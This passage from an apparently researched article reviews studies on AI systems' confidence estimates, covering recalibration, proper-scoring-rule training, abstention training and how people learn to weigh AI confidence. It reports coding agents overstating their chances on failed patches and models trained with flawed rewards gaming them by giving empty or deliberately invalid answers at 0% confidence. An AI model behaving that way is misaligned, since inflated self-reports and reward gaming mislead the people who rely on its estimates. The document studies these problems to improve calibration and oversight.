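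Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates of its finished patches. The expected calibration error fell from 42 percentage points to 1, while the AUROC would have stayed at 0.58. They don't mention testing the curve on tasks it wasn't fitted to, so the 1-point error may be too low. A low calibration error is also easy to achieve, since giving every patch the model's actual success rate of 35% would have produced an error of zero.

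### Why a good curve can go wrong

A recalibration curve works only while the relation between stated confidence and success stays the same. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 85% to 100%. This was far too high on most sets of questions, but about right on one set of commonsense questions, where the model answered roughly 90% correctly. A curve based on the harder questions would have made the estimates for the commonsense questions too low.

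More elaborate corrections also work less well on kinds of questions they weren't trained on. Damani and colleagues trained a second language model on graded answers to judge whether the first model's answers were right. On the kind of question it had trained on, the second model's calibration error was 7 points, compared with 37 for the first model's own estimates. On six other sets of questions, it was 24 points, compared with 46. The correction still helped, but an evaluator who expected an error of 7 points would have greatly underestimated the error on these other questions.

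A new version of the AI system can also make the old curve useless. Correcting Claude Opus 5 for the overconfidence that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found in Opus 4.8 would have made its estimates worse, because Opus 5 usually underrated its programs.

### The contract experiment

How useful a correction is depends on how people use the estimates. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, measured this with simulated contracts for short Python tasks. Each model estimated its chance of solving each task before attempting it. A fixed rule then accepted every contract whose estimate was above a threshold. A success earned 1 and a failure lost 1, and the researchers weighted the tasks so that every model could solve half of them.

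The average profit per contract is

profit = f × (share of solvable tasks accepted) − (1 − f) × (share of unsolvable tasks accepted),

where f is the share of tasks the model can solve, here 0.5. Accepting everything earns nothing on average, and a model that knew exactly what it could solve would earn 0.5.

Someone who takes the estimates at face value should accept any contract with an estimate above 50%. GPT-4.1's estimates were so high that following this rule meant accepting every contract, and the profit was zero. The researchers then used the model's results to find the threshold that would have earned the most. For GPT-4.1 it was 97%, which raised the profit to about 0.10. By the formula, that profit means accepting solvable tasks about 20 percentage points more often than unsolvable ones.

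For a yes-or-no decision, moving the threshold from 50% to 97% has the same effect as a recalibration curve that turns 97% into 50%. Across the models that Barkan and colleagues tested, the rule generally beat chance only after this correction. Even then, the profits were far below 0.5, because the correction removes overconfidence but doesn't improve weak discrimination. These profits were also best-case results, since a real user would have to choose the threshold before knowing the outcomes.

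The correction helped only when the tasks were neither too easy nor too hard. If a model can solve one task in ten, accepting a contract is worthwhile only if the model is more than nine times as likely to give that estimate for a task it can solve as for one it can't. If it can solve nine in ten, declining is worthwhile only if the model is more than nine times as likely to give that estimate for a task it can't solve as for one it can. The models' estimates were rarely that informative, so a user would have done about as well by declining every contract when the tasks were that hard and accepting every contract when they were that easy.

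### Learning from failures

An AI system might also correct itself if it were shown its own failures, as in the earlier experiment with nine paid offers. Barkan and colleagues told the models in the instructions that accepting a task and failing was a sign of overconfidence.

The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became less overconfident and earned much more by the end, unlike GPT-4.1. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

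The models that improved mostly did so by accepting fewer tasks. Their stated chances of success fell only modestly, but this changed many decisions because the models were risk-averse and accepted tasks only when they put the odds well above 50%. For example, a model that requires at least an 80% chance of success will decline a task if its estimate falls from 85% to 75%, even though 75% may still be far too high.

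Most models became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could solve, and several smaller ones became worse. Learning may also have been easier than it would be in practice, because for most of the models the researchers used only tasks that all of those models had solved or all had failed, which left out the borderline cases. They didn't test whether the lessons carried over to another kind of work.

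### Asking the system to look for bugs

A reviewer may notice more faults in a patch when asked to find them than when asked only whether the patch is correct. Kaddour and colleagues tested this by telling the reviewing model to search for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving its estimate.

| Model | Calibration error, ordinary review | Calibration error, bug search | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug search |
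|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42 points | 30 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66 points | 53 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 points | 24 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

In one case, a patch meant to add a new identifier to a library's search results failed. An ordinary reviewer had seen a plausible one-line change and given it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs had followed the data further, found that a later step would still leave the identifier out, and given it 25%.

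The average effect was smaller. Among the patches that failed, the share with an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%. All three models were still overconfident, and their Brier scores of 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26 were still worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%.

The earlier comparison showed that the prompt only lowered GPT's estimates, for good and bad patches alike. A recalibration curve does this better and takes very little effort. The prompt may have added real information to Claude's and Gemini's estimates, but that could be chance.

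The search for bugs didn't affect the success rate, because the patches were already finished. But it raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52 and nearly doubled the number of steps. All the tasks came from one programming benchmark, so it is unclear whether the method works elsewhere.

Another option is to combine two estimates. Kaddour and colleagues took the lower of the estimates made before and after the work, which reduced the calibration error to 32 points for GPT and 31 for Claude but hardly helped Gemini. Taking the higher one gave worse calibration than an ordinary review for all three models, but it also gave GPT and Claude their best AUROCs, 0.68 and 0.65. An evaluator with past results could therefore try taking the higher estimate and then recalibrating it, though so few patches succeeded that the apparent AUROC advantage may not hold in a larger sample.

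### Training with a proper scoring rule

Developers can also train a model to give better estimates. They often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so this reward encourages guessing. It also doesn't discourage false confidence, because the guess earns the same whether the model states a confidence of 20% or 99%.

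A proper scoring rule is a reward for probability estimates that is highest, on average, when one reports what one believes. The Brier score can serve as one if it counts as a penalty. Damani and colleagues subtract it from the usual reward:

reward = correct − (stated confidence − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The next table shows what a model would earn for an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

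| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward | Average with the usual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

In general, if an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the average reward is

p² − (q − p)².

The penalty (q − p)² is zero only when the stated confidence q equals the true probability p that the answer is correct. The other term, p², is larger for answers that are more likely to be correct. The model therefore scores highest by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true probability.

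The reward for correctness is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only this penalty, it soon produced empty or trivial answers and its accuracy fell to zero.

The choice of scoring rule matters too. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, has no limit on its penalty. If it replaces the Brier score in the formula, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a higher reward on average than a real attempt whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. In a toy task where the model had to predict the next draw from five options, the model trained with the logarithmic score nearly always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence, while the one trained with the Brier score made real predictions and got 34% right. On ordinary questions,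 the logarithmic version did not default to invalid answers, but it was slightly less accurate and less well calibrated than the Brier version.

### What the training achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the key paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the remaining text would often leave the answer uncertain. In a separate experiment, they trained it on 15,000 maths problems.

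| Training questions | Test questions | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Usual | 63.0% | 37 points | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 3 points | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | Usual | 53.9% | 46 points | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | With Brier penalty | 56.2% | 21 points | 0.68 |
| Maths | Maths | Usual | 72.9% | 26 points | 0.47 |
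| Maths | Maths | With Brier penalty | 72.7% | 10 points | 0.67 |
| Maths | Five other sets | Usual | 52.5% | 49 points | 0.52 |
| Maths | Five other sets | With Brier penalty | 50.9% | 25 points | 0.60 |

The Brier penalty reduced accuracy on familiar questions by less than one percentage point. Unlike a recalibration curve, it improved discrimination. On unfamiliar questions it roughly halved the calibration error, but the remaining error of 21 or 25 points is still large. The model also sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

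The trained model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, which raised the average length of a HotpotQA response from 92 tokens to 249. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Without the analysis, the calibration error was still 9 points, and responses averaged 113 tokens. Asking the model trained with the usual reward to write the same analysis reduced its error only from 37 points to 34.

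In one variant of this training, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of detailed uncertainty analysis before training it on maths. This gave the best calibration on maths, with an error of 8 points, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%. The model often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number instead. Telling the model not to do this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%, which suggests that it had mostly picked up a bad habit rather than lost knowledge.

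The method also worked on two other small models, though less well on the newer one, Qwen3-8B, whose calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 36 points to 23. These experiments did not test whether the method would work as well on the much larger models behind today's coding agents, or on tasks that take hours.

### Training a model to decide what to attempt

Some users only need the system to hand over the problems it can't solve, not to give a probability. Yang and colleagues found that untrained models attempted too many maths problems. They also trained six small models to decide which problems to attempt and which to hand over.

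In one study, each model tried every training problem five times. A maths problem was labelled solvable if the model got it right at least once, while a multiple-choice science question, where guessing is easier, required at least three correct answers. During reinforcement learning, the model earned +1 if its decision matched the label and −1 if it didn't. This reward teaches the model to predict whether a problem meets the threshold, but not to state how likely it is to succeed.

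The researchers scored the decisions with macro F1, which has a maximum of 1 and gives equal weight to the two choices, so a model can't do well by attempting everything. Training raised the range of scores from 0.49–0.74 to 0.75–0.89 in maths and from 0.42–0.55 to 0.57–0.69 in science. The models' ability to solve problems didn't suffer, averaging 101% of its original level in maths and 102% in science.

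Teaching the models to copy the correct labels was much more damaging, leaving them on average with only 34% of their ability in maths and 20% in science. Teaching them a written reason along with each label preserved 83% to 91% of these abilities, but they usually made worse decisions than the models trained by reinforcement learning.

One of these models often misjudged which maths problems it could solve, even though it attempted 82.4% of them and could solve 81.8%. Only 79.0% of its decisions about whether to attempt a problem were right, so it would have done better by attempting every problem. When trained by reinforcement learning, the same model made the right decision 87.8% of the time.

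The skill partly carried over to other subjects. Yang and colleagues trained two of the models only on maths or science, then tested them on 722 programming problems. The best scores rose from 0.36 to 0.64 for the smaller model and from 0.41 to 0.63 for the larger one, with no loss of programming ability. Both models still attempted at least 83% of the problems, although they solved only 57% to 68% in a single try.

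The training also seems to teach a model something about its own abilities, as well as which problems are hard in general. A model's decisions about which programming problems to attempt matched its own success rate more closely than another model's. When a model with 8 billion parameters decided which problems a 1.7-billion-parameter model should attempt, the share attempted exceeded the smaller model's success rate by 11 percentage points. When the smaller model decided for itself, the gap was 0.3 points. The contrast was weaker across all such pairings, with an average gap of 7 points for mismatched models and 5 for matched ones. Developers who substantially change a model's abilities may therefore have to repeat the training.

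## How can people learn to weigh an AI system's estimates better?

People can learn to correct for an AI system's overconfidence within minutes if they find out immediately whether each answer was right. There is much less evidence that they can learn to combine its estimates correctly with their own measurements. It may work better to keep the two judgements separate, and either use one of them for each case or merge them with a formula.

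### Learning from feedback

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether 200 people could learn from experience how to interpret an AI system's stated confidence. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the answer was right, earned one cent if they were correct, and learned the result immediately.

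Every colour had the same number of dots, so watching them didn't help, and the AI's stated confidence was the only clue. The AI was right half the time for everyone, but the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four patterns of confidence.

| Pattern | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | People's accuracy, trials 1–10 | People's accuracy, trials 41–50 |
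|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident AI, participants accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials but only 19% in the last ten. They still accepted 92% of its right answers at the end, so they weren't simply rejecting everything.

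The reversed pattern was much harder to learn, because high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. In this group, 44% of people failed to learn, meaning they were right at most 60% of the time over the last 20 trials. Fewer than 15% failed in the other three groups. Those who failed with the reversed pattern mostly ended up ignoring the stated confidence.

Li and Steyvers explain this learning with a straight line on the log-odds scale, as recalibration curves do. The constant represents a person's baseline trust in the AI, and the slope represents how much attention they pay to differences in its confidence. After each trial, the person compares what happened with what they expected and adjusts both numbers by a fraction of the difference. The slope changes more when the stated confidence was far from 50%.

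A typical participant at first treated an answer given with 90% confidence as about 86% likely to be right. If that answer was wrong, the rule fitted to the overconfident group would lower the figure to about 77% for the next answer with the same confidence. By the end of the experiment, this group treated a stated 50% as 13% and a stated 80% as about 88%.

People learned most from the results that revealed the AI's bias. When the AI was overconfident, a mistake lowered their baseline trust more than an equally surprising success raised it, while successes had the larger effect when the AI was underconfident. The model correctly predicted 75% of people's individual judgements, so it captures the main pattern but still gets many judgements wrong.

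### Why evaluators may learn more slowly

The AI's confidence in this experiment was unusually informative. Someone who knew exactly how it related to accuracy could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. But GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates of its finished patches had an AUROC of only 0.58. If half its patches worked and its estimates followed the same kind of distribution, even someone who used those estimates perfectly would be right about 56% of the time. It would take roughly 300 patches to have a 50% chance of distinguishing such a small advantage from luck.

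Evaluators also seldom get immediate feedback. They may discover a fault in a patch weeks after its release, and they may never learn whether a patch they rejected would have worked. They would then learn mostly from patches they accepted, so they could go on distrusting good work without noticing.

The participants had no evidence of their own to combine with the AI's. In Li and Steyvers' 2025 experiment, people made their own judgments of the dots first and received feedback after every trial, and their final accuracy was within four points of the predicted best. But the assistants differed in accuracy and confidence, not in how much of the assistants' evidence the participants already had. Neither experiment shows that feedback would stop the double counting that Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists.

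### Showing people the system's record

Summary figures on an AI's accuracy seem to have less effect than experience with it. Stating the AI's accuracy made no detectable difference in the face experiment. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study saw charts of the AI's accuracy and AUROC for several conditions before they began, but in the main analysis they still gave its predictions too little weight.

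The instructions don't mention showing the correct diagnoses for the 50 example X-rays, so the radiologists may have learned what the AI's predictions looked like but not how often they were right. All the radiologists received the same materials, so it is also possible that they would have underweighted the AI even more without those materials.

Familiarity may also matter. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) surveyed 372 primary care doctors in Denmark, who judged written cases of possible urinary tract infection before and after seeing a diagnostic result. The researchers randomly presented the result as either an AI prediction or a dipstick test, a common urine test, and kept its accuracy the same. Doctors changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI prediction than to the dipstick result.

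Doctors have used dipsticks for years, so they may have learned how far to trust them. They may also distrust AI. The comparison doesn't show which group was closer to the right weight, because doctors could be overreacting to the dipstick.

People might therefore learn more from a list of individual predictions and their outcomes than from an overall accuracy figure, but none of these experiments compares the two directly.

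### Training people about their own accuracy

To decide when to follow an AI system, a person has to compare its reliability with her own. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) found that AI help improved performance more for people with low ability. Among people of equal ability, those who judged their own ability accurately benefited more. People who knew their ability was low gained the most.

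Martin, a co-author of that paper, found the same pattern among the radiologists. But when he didn't account for accuracy, the gap between a radiologist's confidence and accuracy had almost no relation to how much the radiologist benefited from help. This is probably because accurate radiologists, who had less to gain from help, also tended to be well calibrated. Martin's estimates imply a correlation of about 0.7 between accuracy and calibration.

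Neither study trained anyone, so neither shows that people would benefit more from AI if they became better calibrated. The more direct evidence on training is modest. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) describes earlier work on exercises such as considering counterfactuals and thinking in bets. These exercises can help people rely on AI more appropriately, but they are not enough on their own.

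Working with an AI system can also worsen people's calibration. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the confidence the AI stated. This made calibration worse for people who were already overconfident but less confident than the AI. Suppose an evaluator feels 70% sure of her judgements and is right 60% of the time. If working with an agent that usually states 90% raises her confidence to 80% and her accuracy stays the same, she goes from 10 points overconfident to 20.

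### Letting one side decide

People may not need training if they don't have to combine the AI's estimates with their own. Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether each X-ray should be assigned to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The assignment depends only on the AI's prediction.

In the calculation, the AI's predictions are free, a radiologist's reading costs $10, and a false alarm is about half as bad as a missed condition. A radiologist should read the X-ray only if doing so reduces the expected cost of errors by more than $10.

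If a missed condition costs $100, a radiologist's reading pays for itself only if it prevents errors equivalent to ten missed conditions per 100 patients. Radiologists working alone made errors equivalent to only about 12 missed conditions per 100 patients when looking for airspace opacity, so there is little room for such a large improvement. If a missed condition costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case.

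As errors become more expensive, radiologists should read a larger share of the X-rays, up to 51%, and should read most of these without seeing the AI's prediction. The assignment with the fewest errors would be more accurate than having a radiologist read everything alone, and would save $4.90 per patient.

The AI's uncertain predictions made radiologists' readings worse. When its confident predictions helped them, the AI alone did even better. For these reasons, few cases go to radiologists with AI help.

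If radiologists updated correctly, seeing a prediction could only help them, so there would be no reason to hide it. With a missed condition costing $10,000, the AI alone would still decide 21% of cases, because a radiologist would reach the same decision anyway. A radiologist with AI help would decide the other 79%. Separating the AI from the radiologists is therefore a way to work around people's mistakes, and better training could make it unnecessary.

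These results come from a calculation, not a trial of the new arrangement. Radiologists might behave differently if they knew they were getting only the cases that were hard for the AI. The calculation also covers one finding at a time, although a real X-ray may show several.

The arrangement also works only if the AI system's confident predictions are usually right. The coding models that Kaddour and colleagues tested gave high estimates to most of their failed patches, so accepting those estimates without review would let most of them through.

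### Calling in a second person

A simpler arrangement uses both judgements without asking anyone to weigh them. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI system judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides.

In every dataset the researchers examined, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It was also more accurate in almost all cases where the AI explained its judgement. Berger and colleagues attribute the result to people's difficulty telling correct from incorrect advice.

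Suppose people are right 70% of the time, the AI system is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The first person and the AI are both right in 56% of cases and disagree in 38%, so the final accuracy is

0.56 + 0.38 × 0.70 = 83%.

That is better than either could do alone, though it requires a second person for more than a third of the cases. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the same procedure would be right 87% of the time, which is worse than following the AI. Shared errors would also reduce the benefit, because if a person and an AI system made the same mistake, their answers would match and nobody would check.

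### Combining by formula

An organisation can also ask for the person's estimate before showing her the AI's, and leave the weighing to a formula. For a yes-or-no question, a natural choice is

merged log-odds = a + b × (person's log-odds) + c × (AI system's log-odds),

where past cases with known outcomes determine a, b and c. The formula corrects the average miscalibration of both sources. It also allows for shared evidence, because fitting the two weights together gives the AI credit only for what it adds to the person's estimate. With enough past cases, it should arrive at the right weights without anyone having to estimate the overlap.

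Agarwal and colleagues used a formula of this type to combine the AI's prediction with the probability a radiologist gave after seeing the clinical history but not the prediction. On their radiology data, the combination reached an AUROC of 0.88 and outperformed 86% of the radiologists, compared with 78% for the AI alone. When radiologists did the combining themselves, there was no gain on average.

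The gain was small for some findings. For airspace opacity, the formula outperformed 71% of radiologists and the AI outperformed 69%. For a collapsed lung, the two figures were the same. The researchers appear to have fitted and assessed the formula on the same cases, although a formula with so few adjustable numbers can overfit only a little. In the image-labelling study by Kerrigan and colleagues, a different formula also made fewer errors than either the people or the classifier.

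Getting enough data is a bigger obstacle for someone evaluating a coding agent. With 200 past patches and an agent whose ratings are as weak as those in the example, the 95% confidence interval for the agent's weight would be roughly ±0.8, which is wide enough to include both ignoring the agent and giving it full weight. Narrowing the interval to ±0.2 would take about 3,000 patches.

People may also deliberately misreport their estimates once they know that a formula will use them. Suppose the evaluator thinks a patch has a 10% chance of being correct, but fears that the agent's rating will get too much weight. If she reports 1% instead, the merged estimate falls from 16% to 2%. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that people might respond strategically and leave the question to future work.

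Paying people for the accuracy of their own reports, under a proper scoring rule, should reduce this incentive. Some of the radiologists had such a bonus, but no formula used their answers, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus would reduce the incentive.

### A procedure for evaluators

An evaluator who regularly reviews an agent's patches could follow these steps.

1. Write down your own probability before looking at the agent's estimate. The evidence is indirect. Berger and colleagues found that independent judgements led to better decisions, and *As Confidence Aligns* shows how an AI system's confidence can change a person's own. Neither tested evaluators who combine the two numbers later.
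2. Record both estimates and the eventual outcome, and test a sample of the patches you rejected. Participants in Li and Steyvers' experiment learned from outcomes, but they saw them immediately and kept no written record, so this evidence is also indirect.
3. Correct the agent's estimates with a recalibration curve, and fit a new one when the agent or the type of task changes. There is direct evidence that such curves remove most of the overconfidence on similar tasks. There is only indirect evidence that evaluators make better decisions with the corrected numbers, from the city-photo experiment, where calibrated confidence helped people more than miscalibrated confidence did.
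4. Check what the agent knew that you didn't. If it only read the same test results, keep your own estimate. This follows from Bayes' rule, and the radiologists' double counting suggests that people need the reminder. Whether a reminder helps is untested.
5. Once the record is long enough, merge the estimates with a fitted formula. Until then, if you and the agent disagree about whether the patch works, ask a colleague who has seen neither estimate to test it. Both methods have direct support from other tasks, but the evidence is indirect for coding agents, whose estimates are often much less informative.
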